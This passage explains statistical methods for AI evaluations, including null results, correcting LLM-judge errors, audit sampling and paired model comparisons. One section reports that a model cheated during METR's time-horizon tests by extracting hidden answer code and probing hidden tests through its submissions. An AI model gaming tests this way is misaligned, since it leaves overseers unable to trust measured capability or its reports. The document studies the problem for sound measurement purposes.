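The intention-to-treat figure is more relevant to someone who needs a usable answer from the whole system, while the per-protocol figure is more relevant to someone asking whether ReAct makes Gemini's choices less safe, though the unreadable answers it excludes may have come from unusual questions. Some of the difference may also be due to the test setup. Gemini's parsing failure rate was 3.0% through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, but 0.6% through each of two Google services. A configuration error had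 also limited scaffolded responses to 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048. The intention-to-treat and per-protocol effects both fall within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating pooled differences as negligible, so the reversal would mainly mislead a reader who looked only at the sign.

Gringras excluded some null results even under intention-to-treat scoring. The exclusions from the 62,808 planned records included 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the output limit, and 2,066 records in which the wrong model had answered or the stored prompt was wrong. Running the same judge again recovered 996 judge failures and left only five.

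When few results are missing, it hardly matters how they are counted. In *AusClinBench*, an accuracy benchmark, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, once with the relevant rule supplied and once without. Of the 7,952 results, 38 were missing, most of them from one question for which Epstein had supplied an outdated rule. The largest reported change from counting unparseable answers as wrong was Claude Fable 5's drop from 82.2% to 81.0%. That model had 111 correct answers out of 135 parseable ones, with two more unparseable, so counting both as correct would have raised its score only to 113/137 = 82.5%.

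### Cheating as a disputed result

A run can also finish normally and leave testers unsure whether its result should count. METR (2026) had this problem when trying to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, a capability measure defined as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

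*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports three METR time-horizon estimates that differ in how they treat runs where the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon |
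|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

The interval around the 71-hour estimate is very wide, but it excludes the 11.3-hour estimate from METR's usual rule. Discarding the runs removed the data for several long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes these as some of the most informative tasks, and long tasks matter most for estimating a long time horizon.

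How to count a run in which the model cheated depends on the claim being made. If METR wants to know whether the model can do the task honestly, the run is not a success, but it also doesn't show that an honest attempt would have failed. In a safety benchmark for cheating, the same run would be a failure, not a missing result. All three estimates also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, since each counts an undetected cheat as a success.

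### Published conventions

Benchmarks differ most in how they treat technical faults. Epstein never scores a timeout or a connection error as a wrong answer, and it excludes unparseable replies but reports their number. It gives a model no score if too many results are missing. One model has no score because the provider rejected all 284 calls, and another because 67 of 284 replies were empty, which would have left a biased subset of questions. The benchmark's software also doesn't report whether the leading model passes the required standard while any result is missing.

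*Benchmarks as Software* keeps timeouts in its Terminal-Bench analysis but removes runs affected by crashes, login errors and provider interruptions. The removed runs make up about 27% of the total, so worst-case bounds over all runs would be about 27 percentage points apart. If the faults occurred at random, the filtered scores are probably close to those from a fault-free test. That assumption is important to check because so many runs were removed.

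*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a capability paper on how models combine evidence, separates faults in the connection from faults in the answer. Refusals, empty outputs and unparseable answers stay in every estimate, with a score equal to the probability the model was given at the start, as if it had learned nothing from the evidence. Network errors, server errors and timeouts get at most one replay, and total replays are capped at 5% for each configuration, or 595 in the main experiment. If the replay also fails, the run counts as a failed answer but is labelled as a technical failure, so readers can see the technical failure rate and undo the rule if necessary.

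*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of cybersecurity agents, records infrastructure failures separately instead of silently rerunning them. This matters in small experiments. In one part of the study, each model had 15 initial runs, so a single run accounted for almost seven percentage points. Zou and Xu (2026) take the simplest approach in *WORTH Benchmark*, a reasoning test based on mystery stories. They report both the total of 70 formal runs and the 67 with content they could score.

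Some safety benchmarks also exclude runs that finished without a technical fault. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) places malicious instructions inside Android apps and tests whether an agent operating the phone follows them. A weak agent may never reach the instructions, so the benchmark excludes such runs from its attack success rate to avoid counting incompetence as safety. The resulting rate is suitable for measuring resistance to attack, but it does not describe how often a user who assigns these tasks would be harmed. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports attack success rates both for all evaluated cases and for those in which the agent finished its task. For the second rate, it reports cases with no task score separately.

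### Counting equipment faults as failures

One objection to the failure rule is that it counts technical faults against the model. If the tester's network dropped all 80 of B's missing runs, most of B's 27.0% failure rate reflects network faults. A model hosted on unreliable servers would also look more dangerous than the same model hosted elsewhere, and its developer could not fix this by making the model safer.

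This is a sound argument against using 27.0% as B's score, but a weaker one against publishing 27.0% as an upper bound. The bound is how high the failure rate could be, given what the tester failed to observe, and publishing it does not imply that the model failed those cases. Readers of a table could easily mistake the bound for the score, so it needs a label and should not replace the main rate.

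If an agent tends to crash its sandbox while attempting something harmful, excluding every run with a technical fault removes the runs that should count against it. A tester who excludes all crashes also has little reason to find out what caused them.

Rerunning the affected cases can help separate equipment faults from behaviour. If random faults hit 7.5% of A's runs, only about two of its 30 null cases should be null again on a second run. If 20 are, something about those cases is probably causing the problem, and the tester should inspect them before attributing the null results to an equipment fault.

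Reruns are suitable for dropped connections, but they can distort the failure rate when the model's own output triggers the null result. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully half the time, and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers. Each run then has a 5% chance of a visible harmful answer, a 45% chance of a block and a 50% chance of a safe answer. A tester who reruns the case until they get a verdict will record a failure only about 9% of the time (0.05/0.55), although the model fails 50% of the time. Testers should therefore keep the first result in the log and limit the number of reruns, as *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* does for connection faults.

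## Estimating the rate when only some labels have been checked

Besides Model A's 30 null results, the 370 responses that the judge scored are also uncertain, because it may have mislabeled some of them. Rereading all 370 by hand would make the judge pointless, so testers usually audit only some of them. The conclusions they can draw depend on which responses they audit.

An audit of verdicts can change the number of failures, and an audit of cases can change the list of cases, for example when one turns out to have a wrong answer key. Either audit can cover a random sample or only the items flagged by some warning sign. Checking flagged items usually finds more errors per hour, but it gives no information about the unflagged items.

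### Checking the flags and sampling the rest

Suppose people reread the 37 responses that the judge marked as failures and agree about 30 of them. Dividing 30 by 370 gives 8.1%, but this assumes that the judge was right about all 333 responses it marked safe. To check this, the testers draw 50 of the 333 at random and find two failures. Each of the 50 stands for 333/50 = 6.66 responses, so the two failures represent about 13.3 failures among the 333.

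| Judge's verdict | Responses | Checked | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 37 | 37 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Safe | 333 | 50 | 2 | 6.66 | 13.3 |
| Total | 370 | 87 | 32 | | 43.3 |

The estimated failure rate is 43.3/370, or 11.7%. This is higher than A's uncorrected rate, because the misses lowered that rate by more than the false alarms raised it.

This method is *inverse-probability weighting*. Each checked response is given a weight of 1 divided by its probability of being selected for checking. The testers checked every flagged response, so those have a weight of 1. Each of the others had a 50/333 chance of being selected, so those have a weight of 333/50, or about 6.7. Without weights, the testers would divide 32 failures by 87 checked responses and get 37%. That figure gives flagged responses too much influence, because they make up 43% of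 the checked responses but only 10% of all the results.

Audit coverage here is 87/370, or 23.5% overall, but 100% for the flagged responses and 15% for the others. Reporting both of these rates shows readers where the uncertainty lies. Here it all comes from the sample of 50 unflagged responses, two of which were failures. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that sample runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, and applying those rates to all 333 unflagged responses gives an overall failure rate of roughly 8.6% to 20.4%. (The true interval is slightly narrower, because 50 is a sizeable part of 333.) The design is still more efficient than a simple random sample of 87 responses, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points against 3.0.

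The interval depends on the checked responses having been drawn at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such an interval from bounds that need no sampling assumption. With 283 responses unchecked, A's failure rate could be as low as 32/370 = 8.6% if none of them are failures, or as high as 315/370 = 85.1% if all of them are.

Choi and colleagues tested the weighting on accuracy benchmarks, grouping answers by the tested model's stated confidence. That confidence was often too high, but this did not bias the estimates, because the groups only determined which answers to check. The size of the error did depend on how the testers divided their labels among the groups. With 200 human labels on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 when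 larger groups got more.

Selection probabilities can also differ from item to item. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates what share of views go to posts that break a policy. Posts with more views or higher risk scores are more likely to enter the daily sample, so the estimate divides each sampled post's contribution by its probability of selection. The system never uses the risk score as a label. Every post keeps some chance of selection, which is necessary because weighting can't correct for a group that testers never sample.

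A common correction multiplies the reported failure rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that really are failures. This removes the false alarms but leaves out every failure that the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses this correction after comparing language-model judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and finding that the judges often inflate attack success rates. For model A, the correction gives 10.0% × 30/37 = 8.1%, the same rate as checking only the flagged responses.

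### How many unflagged verdicts to check

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on selected items can never give a useful limit on what the selection missed. The paper is about filters that choose documents for legal or scientific review, but a judge that flags responses is the same kind of filter. If every unflagged response were a failure, the labels on the flagged responses would be the same, and so would any calculation based on them. An audit of A's 37 flags is therefore compatible with any failure rate from 8.1% to 98.1%.

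To limit the misses, testers have to sample the unflagged responses. Suppose A's testers want to rule out five or more misses among the 333 with 95% confidence. If there were five, the probability that a random audit of n responses found none of them would be at most

(1 − n/333)^5.

If five of the 333 responses are missed failures, the probability that a random sample of n responses includes none of them is about (1 − n/333)^5. Setting this to 0.05 gives n = 333 × (1 − 0.05^(1/5)), or about 150. If people check 150 randomly chosen responses and find no failures, they can therefore exclude five or more misses with about 95% confidence. The binomial formula behind the rule of three gives about 200, which is more than necessary, because it assumes the same response can be drawn twice.

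The number of checks required rises quickly as the number of misses to be ruled out falls. Ruling out ten or more misses among the 333 responses takes about 87 checks that find no misses, while ruling out a single miss takes 317. Choosing carefully which responses to check can reduce these numbers, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit for all valid audits, including those that use earlier answers to pick each item. To rule out five misses among 333, an audit that reliably succeeds when there are no misses must check at least 63 responses on average.

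These guarantees assume that the human labels are correct and that the testers finalized the judge before they saw the audit. If they read the audited responses and then rewrite the judge's instructions, they need a new random sample to certify the new judge.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Many testers have no audit of the run in question, but know from earlier work how often their judge makes mistakes. A judge's *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of true failures that it flags. Its *specificity*, Sp, is the share of safe responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge flags Se × θ correctly and (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ) wrongly, so the apparent rate is

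q = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives q = (Se + Sp − 1)θ + (1 − Sp), and therefore

θ = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, with a screening test in place of the judge. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, an apparent rate of 10% is corrected to (0.10 − 0.05)/0.80 = 6.25%. If 6.25% of responses failed, the judge would flag 85% of the failures, which is 5.3% of all responses, and 5% of the safe responses, which is 4.7% of all responses, for a total of 10%.

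An apparent rate of 4% becomes (0.04 − 0.05)/0.80 = −1.25%. The estimate is negative because this judge should flag about 5% of responses even from a model that never fails. An apparent rate below 5% means the number of flags was low by chance or the judge's specificity on these responses is above 0.95. Testers usually report a negative estimate as zero, but this is much weaker evidence of safety than zero flags from a judge that makes no false alarms.

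False alarms matter more as failures become rarer, because there are more safe responses to misjudge. The table uses the same judge.

| True failure rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Apparent rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21.25% | 3.75% | 25.0% | 15% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 13.0% | 35% |
| 1% | 0.85% | 4.95% | 5.8% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.085% | 4.995% | 5.1% | 98% |

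When the true rate is 25%, the misses and false alarms cancel out. When it is 1%, the apparent rate is almost six times the true rate. Catching every failure would raise the apparent rate to 5.95%, while improving the specificity to 0.99 would lower it to 1.8%. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their judge's instructions to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set level. In their example, the true rate is 0.1%, the judge catches 90% of violations, and only one safe item in a thousand triggers a false alarm, yet the measured rate is still 90% too high. They apply the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

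The last column also shows why a precision figure from one test is unsafe to use in another. The same judge has a precision of 85% when 25% of responses fail and 15% when 1% fail. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the failure rate in this way, although they can change with the kind of response.

### Getting the error rates right

Sensitivity is calculated over the true failures and specificity over the safe responses, but published audits do not always use these denominators. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two safety experts label a stratified random sample of 270 responses, an audit coverage of 18.8%. It reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, and concludes that the judge misses one violation in ten. However, these rates are the 10 false positives and 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. The reported precision of 94.4%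 implies that about 195 of the responses were violations and about 75 were safe, so the judge missed about 13% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe responses. Using the published rates in the correction would therefore give the wrong failure rate.

A selected sample causes a subtler error, which medical statisticians call *verification bias*. People checked 87 of model A's responses. The judge had flagged 30 of the 32 failures they found and passed 48 of the 55 safe responses, which suggests a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 87%. Correcting with these figures changes A's rate from 10% to −3.4%. The error comes from treating the 87 responses as typical, when the testers had deliberately included every response the judge had flagged.

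With the weights restored, A has about 43.3 failures, of which the judge caught 30, so the judge's sensitivity is 69%. By the same method, its specificity is 97.9%. The correction now gives 11.7%, the same as the weighted estimate, so testers who have a random audit of their own results can skip it. The correction is useful when the error rates come from a different set of responses, but it then assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both sets. This assumption can fail when the tested model changes, because one model's style of answering may be harder to judge than another's.

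### Uncertainty in the calibration sample

The responses that both people and the judge have labelled form the *calibration sample*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of the corrected rate when the calibration sample is random. With n responses that only the judge has labelled and h that people have labelled too, it is approximately

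[q(1 − q)/n + (θ × Se(1 − Se) + (1 − θ) × Sp(1 − Sp))/h] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The first term inside the brackets is the sampling error of the judge's rate. The second is the error from estimating sensitivity and specificity from h human labels. The division at the end magnifies both terms, and the magnification is severe when the judge barely distinguishes failures from safe responses, because Se + Sp − 1 is then close to zero.

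Suppose that, in a calibration sample of 320 responses, the judge flagged 17 of the 20 failures and 15 of the 300 safe responses. This gives the sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.95 used above. For 370 further responses with an apparent rate of 10%, the uncorrected 95% margin is 3.1 percentage points. Dividing by 0.80 raises it to 3.8, and including the uncertainty of the calibration sample raises it to 4.9. The corrected rate is 6.25%, plus or minus 4.9 points. Even if the judge scored a million more responses, the margin would not fall below 3.1 points, because the estimates of its error rates would still come from the same 320 human labels.

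Most of that limit comes from the 300 safe responses, because failures are rare and the specificity term therefore has the most weight. But the sensitivity is estimated from only 20 failures, so one more miss would lower it from 0.85 to 0.80.

### Combining judge and human labels

In this example, the 320 human labels also give a direct estimate of the failure rate, 20/320 = 6.25%, with a margin of 2.7 points. The corrected estimate has a wider margin, however many judge verdicts it uses, because the correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy and ignores the failure rate among them.

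Chen and colleagues compare the correction with methods that use both. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) takes the judge's rate on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the rate in the calibration sample. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and moves it part of the way toward the PPI estimate. The table shows each method applied to the same calibration sample, in which the judge flagged 10%, and assumes that the judge flagged 12% of a very large second set. The margins are approximate and include only the uncertainty from the 320 human labels.

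| Method | Calculation | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 20/320 | 6.25% | ±2.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | (12% − 5%)/0.80 | 8.75% | ±3.1 points |
| PPI | 12% − (10% − 6.25%) | 8.25% | ±2.6 points |
| PPI++ | 6.25% + 0.52 × (12% − 10%) | 7.3% | ±2.0 points |

The factor of 0.52 minimises the variance. It equals the failure rate among flagged responses in the calibration sample (17/32 = 53%) minus the rate among unflagged ones (3/288 = 1%), so the PPI++ estimate can also be written as 12% × 17/32 + 88% × 3/288. This has the same form as model A's weighted estimate, 10% × 30/37 + 90% × 2/50. Chen and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail labels, the best-tuned PPI++ reaches the lowest variance possible in large samples. They also prove that ordinary PPI always has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and their simulations give the same ranking.

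Calibrating a judge can take more human labels than checking the target model's answers directly. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches, using a Rogan-Gladen-type correction for the judge and having each of eight models judge the other seven. On MMLU-Pro, calibrating the judge needed fewer human labels in only six of the 56 pairings, and on a harder test with images it never did. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 is usually right on this test, so a judge can score well by accepting nearly every answer, even if it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. These figures come from accuracy tests and cover only the plain correction. Methods that use both sets of labels should do better.

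With very few human labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. The two judge rates can vary only within limits set by the human labels. These limits are deliberately tight, with a 75% probability of containing the true value rather than 95%, which adds some bias but reduces random error. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative, mostly when human labels were scarce.

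### When the judge flags nothing

No correction works if the judge gives no signal. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, June 2026) studied a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders over several turns of conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated gate meant to catch bad ones flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. This was quality monitoring of a product rather than a safety benchmark. The 23 is also a count of defects, not failed conversations, so it does not give a failure rate of 23%.

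With q = 0, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is Sp − 1, which is at most zero, so the corrected failure rate is zero or less for any judge better than chance. If testers use the measured sensitivity, 0/23, and assume no false alarms, the formula becomes 0/0. Only the human review found any problems. In an earlier batch, the gate had caught two of nine recurring problems. If a gate with a sensitivity of about 0.2 and no false alarms flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate would be about 50%. Zhang, Wang and Lei treat such figures as a rough guide because they measured sensitivity by type of problem rather than by turn of conversation.

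The judge had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but its form had no category for errors in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. It filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". The gate did not use the form and was triggered only when the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule. An auditor who compared the judge's notes with human labels would have found that the judge detected bugs fairly well, but the published number came from the gate, which the notes could not affect. Testers should therefore measure sensitivity on the final verdict that enters the failure rate.

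People miss defects too. When two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but both found defects in only 8 of the same conversations. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects, so the true number was probably higher.

A safety benchmark with a weak refusal detector has the same problem as the silent gate. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) marks some of its own results as "scorer-unvalidated". These include the XSTest results, where the scorer recognises refusals by ten text patterns and nobody has audited how many refusals it misses.

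### Verified and judged violations

In some benchmarks, a program can prove certain failures, so the judge only has to label the remaining cases. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gives agents security-testing tasks with a limit on what they may touch. In one task, the agent must find out whether an ordinary helpdesk user can read a code hidden in a restricted ticket, without changing who owns any ticket. The agent can read the code only by reassigning the ticket to itself, so submitting the code proves that it broke the rule. It may also have broken the rule if it submits nothing.

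Let v be the share of runs with a verified violation and q the share of the remaining runs that the judge flags. The combined rate is

v + (1 − v)q.

The judge reads only the runs without a submitted code, so its mistakes cannot remove a verified violation from the count. Eight models each had 180 runs under a stated limit, or 1,440 in total. The program verified 227 violations, which gives a floor of 15.8%. The judge flagged 331 of the other 1,213 runs, and adding these to the verified violations gives a rate of 558/1,440, or 38.8%. In 46 of those 331 runs, the code appears in the agent's logs although the agent never submitted it, so the floor could reasonably be 273/1,440, or 19.0%.

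To measure the judge's errors, Caldwell and colleagues drew 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had not, and an expert labelled them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert found 36 violations, all among the flagged runs. The judge had therefore passed 50 of the 64 safe runs, an unweighted specificity of 78%. But flagged runs made up half of the sample and only 27% of all the runs judged. Weighting the sample to match that 27% share raises the specificity to 90.5%.

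Caldwell and colleagues then apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to q alone, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, v is 9.4% and q is 22.7%, so the combined rate is 30.0%. The correction lowers q to 14.6% and the combined rate to 22.6%. For all eight models together, it lowers the rate from 38.8% to about 32%.

The correction can be rough for a single model, as it is for Trinity-Large-Thinking. The judge flagged 16 of the model's 172 unverified runs, or 9.3%, slightly less than the 9.5% expected from false alarms alone. The corrected q is therefore negative and is set to zero, so the estimate counts all 16 flags as false alarms and includes only the eight verified violations, a rate of 4.4%. The expert had agreed with 72% of flags across all models, so at least one of the 16 was probably real. Caldwell and colleagues present the corrected rates as a sensitivity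 analysis and keep the uncorrected ones as their main result.

The correction also depends heavily on the calibration sample. On an earlier set of 100 runs labelled by five people, the same judge had a specificity of 65.4%. Correcting with that figure would reduce the violation rate to zero for six of the eight models. However, eight of the judge's nine false alarms in that set were on runs that one or two of the five people had also marked as violations, so the low specificity mostly reflects disputed cases. The judge's estimated sensitivity of 100% is also uncertain. The expert found no violations in 50 unflagged runs, but up to 5.8% of all 882 unflagged runs could still contain one. At that upper limit, the corrected rate across all eight models would rise from 32% to about 36%.

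### Misreading the rate from a selected audit

Readers can easily mistake the percentage from an audit of flagged items for a rate over the whole benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a capability benchmark of 500 programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of them, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited problems, for example, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions.

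OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem hard to solve, so this selection favours flawed problems. The 59.4% found to be flawed amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. The review did not audit the other 362, so the true share could be anywhere from 16.4%, if none of those are flawed, to 88.8%, if all are. Applying 59.4% to the whole benchmark would give 297 flawed problems, more than three times as many as the engineers found. The other 362 probably contain fewer overly strict tests, but they could contain more tests so lenient that a wrong solution passes, because o3 would have solved those problems easily.

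Berriche and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which are also capability tests. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key. An automated verifier with web search checked 998 of them, confirmed 238 errors in the key (23.8%) and rejected 653 flags (65.4%). They warn that 23.8% is the precision of the flagging method, not an error rate for the benchmarks. The 238 errors are 0.5% of the 48,662 questions, which is the minimum error rate if the verifier was right. The method would not flag questions on which the models and the key share the same mistake.

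The choice of which responses to label also affects estimates of a judge's accuracy. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two raters label 240 responses to attacks, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. The paper notes that the proportions in this sample do not estimate attack success rates. After settling their differences, the raters classed 132 responses as clearly safe or clearly harmful, and GPT-4o's verdict matched theirs on 103 of these, or 78%. Agreement on ordinary responses would probably be higher, because hard cases were overrepresented in the sample. However, the 78% excludes the 108 responses that the raters found ambiguous, which a pass-or-fail judge would still have to label safe or harmful.

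## Comparing models over the same cases

Most readers want failure rates so they can compare models. The comparison is easiest to interpret when the rates have a *fixed denominator*, meaning that the tester divides every model's failures by the number of cases in the same list, whatever happened in the runs. Hard cases then stay in every model's denominator. The tester can also match results case by case, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between two models.

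Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use fixed denominators in *JMed48k*, an accuracy benchmark built from Japanese healthcare licensing exams. They score every model on the same 9,905 text-only questions, and every model that accepts images on the same 2,579 questions with images. They count refusals, unparseable answers, provider errors and lost results as wrong, to stop systems from "improving apparent accuracy by abstaining on difficult items". They exclude 93 other questions for every model because the health ministry had withdrawn them or had not published a single usable answer. Those questions remain in the released data with blank answers.

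In a safety test, dividing failures by all cases counts an unanswered case as a safe answer, so a model can lower its full-set rate by returning nothing. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx publication tables (v0)* show how large this effect can be on a benchmark of 250 patient cases, 156 of which need escalation to more urgent care. The tables give two rates of missed escalations, both divided by 156, but only the second counts an unusable output as a miss.

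| Model | Unusable outputs not counted as missed | Unusable outputs counted as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3/156 = 1.9% | 15/156 = 9.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5/156 = 3.2% | 5/156 = 3.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9/156 = 5.8% | 50/156 = 32.1% |

GPT-4o-mini has the lowest rate of the eleven models by the first count and the fifth lowest by the second. Gemini 3 Pro Preview falls from joint fourth to last. Both counts use the same denominator, so a fixed denominator does not remove the advantage of not answering unless the rule for null results also does so.

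### Pairing the results

Suppose two more invented models, X and Y, each give a verdict on all 400 cases. X fails 40 and Y fails 28.

| | Y fails | Y passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X fails | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| X passes | 3 | 357 | 360 |
| Total | 28 | 372 | 400 |

X's failure rate is 10% and Y's is 7%, a difference of 3 percentage points. If the two models had run on separate sets of 400 cases, the standard error of the difference would be

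√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93)/400] = 0.0197,

which gives a 95% margin of 3.9 points. The interval would include zero, so the tester could not rule out that the models are equally safe.

But the models ran on the same cases, and both failed 25 of them. If their failures were unrelated, they would share only about three (40 × 28/400 = 2.8). Some cases are evidently hard for both models. If another list contained more of these cases, both failure rates would rise and the difference would barely change.

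A paired analysis uses this overlap. It gives each case a score of 1 if only X fails, −1 if only Y fails, and 0 if the models agree. Let b be the number of cases that only X fails and c the number that only Y fails. The average score is (b − c)/n, which is 12/400, or 3 points as before. Its standard error is

√[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n] = √[(0.045 − 0.0009)/400] = 0.0105,

so the margin is 2.1 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,400 cases per model to be this precise.

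*McNemar's test* measures how surprising the split between b and c would be if the models had the same failure rate. Each of the 18 cases on which they disagree would then be equally likely to be X's failure or Y's, like a coin toss. The probability of three or fewer heads in 18 tosses is (1 + 18 + 153 + 816)/2^18 = 0.0038. The exact version of the test doubles this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.008. The 382 cases on which the models agree do not affect the p-value.

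Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, use the same test in an audit of an accuracy benchmark for sorting scanned pages into 16 categories. They gave each model the same documents with three different prompts. On a set of 1,001 documents, gpt-oss-20b was right 84.3% of the time with one prompt and 82.3% with another. It was right only with the first prompt on 34 documents and only with the other on 14. The paired interval for the difference runs from 0.65 to 3.35 points. An unpaired interval would have had a margin of about 3.3 points and included zero. Larson and Leach say an unpaired test on such data is not only less powerful but invalid, because it assumes the two sets of results are independent.

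Pairing also makes rare failures easier to compare. Kaur estimates that telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per system, which matches the standard formula for a one-sided test on unpaired results. If the safer system failed only cases that the other system also failed, a one-sided exact McNemar test would need only about 1,340 prompts. However long the list is, a two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold still needs at least six cases that one model fails and the other passes. If one model fails five cases and the other fails none, the p-value is 2 × 0.5^5 = 0.0625, while six failures against none gives 0.031.

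Pairing narrows the margin when the models tend to fail the same cases. If both models fail at random, as model F does, their failures overlap only by chance and pairing barely helps. Like the population intervals for a single model, the paired interval describes uncertainty about the wider class of cases and assumes that the cases are independent. If the 15 cases that only X failed were five variants of each of three scenarios, a p-value of 0.008 would greatly overstate the evidence.

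Two systems with equal failure rates can fail different cases. Xun and colleagues tested models on 2,579 questions with their images and again without them. For one model, Hulu-Med 4B, the images raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. But the model got 8.3% of the questions right only with the images and 8.0% right only without them, so removing the images changed the outcome on about one question in six. Similarly, if an update to a model fixed 30 safety failures and introduced 30 others, the failure rate would stay the same, and only the paired table would show the new failures.

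### When null results decide the order

Models A and B cannot be paired on every case, because A has 30 null results and B has 80. B looks safer if the tester excludes null results or counts them as passes, but A looks safer if the tester counts them as failures.

The worst-case bounds for each model also give bounds for the difference. A minus B is lowest when all of A's null cases would have passed and all of B's would have failed, and it is highest in the opposite situation:

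(f_A − f_B − m_B)/n ≤ A − B ≤ (f_A + m_A − f_B)/n,

where f is a model's recorded failures and m its null results. This gives (37 − 28 − 80)/400 = −17.75 points and (37 + 30 − 28)/400 = +9.75 points. The range includes zero, so the results do not settle which model is safer on this list. Its width of 27.5 points is the sum of the two null shares, 7.5% and 20%, and it doesn't depend on whether the models have null results on the same cases.

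How often the null cases would have failed determines where in the range the truth probably lies. If the same share of null cases would have failed for both models, B has more failures than A when that share is above 18%, the point at which their totals are equal (28 + 80 × 0.18 = 37 + 30 × 0.18). This threshold is about twice B's failure rate among scored cases. A share that high would be unlikely if a random network fault had caused the nulls, but quite possible if a filter had removed harmful responses.

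In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), an accuracy benchmark, the order of the top three models depended on whether invalid answers were counted as wrong or dropped. Li and Huang tested six models on 2,492 multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. They counted invalid answers as wrong but also reported results without them.

| Model | Correct | Invalid | Invalid counted as wrong | Invalid dropped |
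|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 1,883 | 124 | 75.56% | 79.52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,871 | 6 | 75.08% | 75.26% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,865 | 149 | 74.84% | 79.60% |

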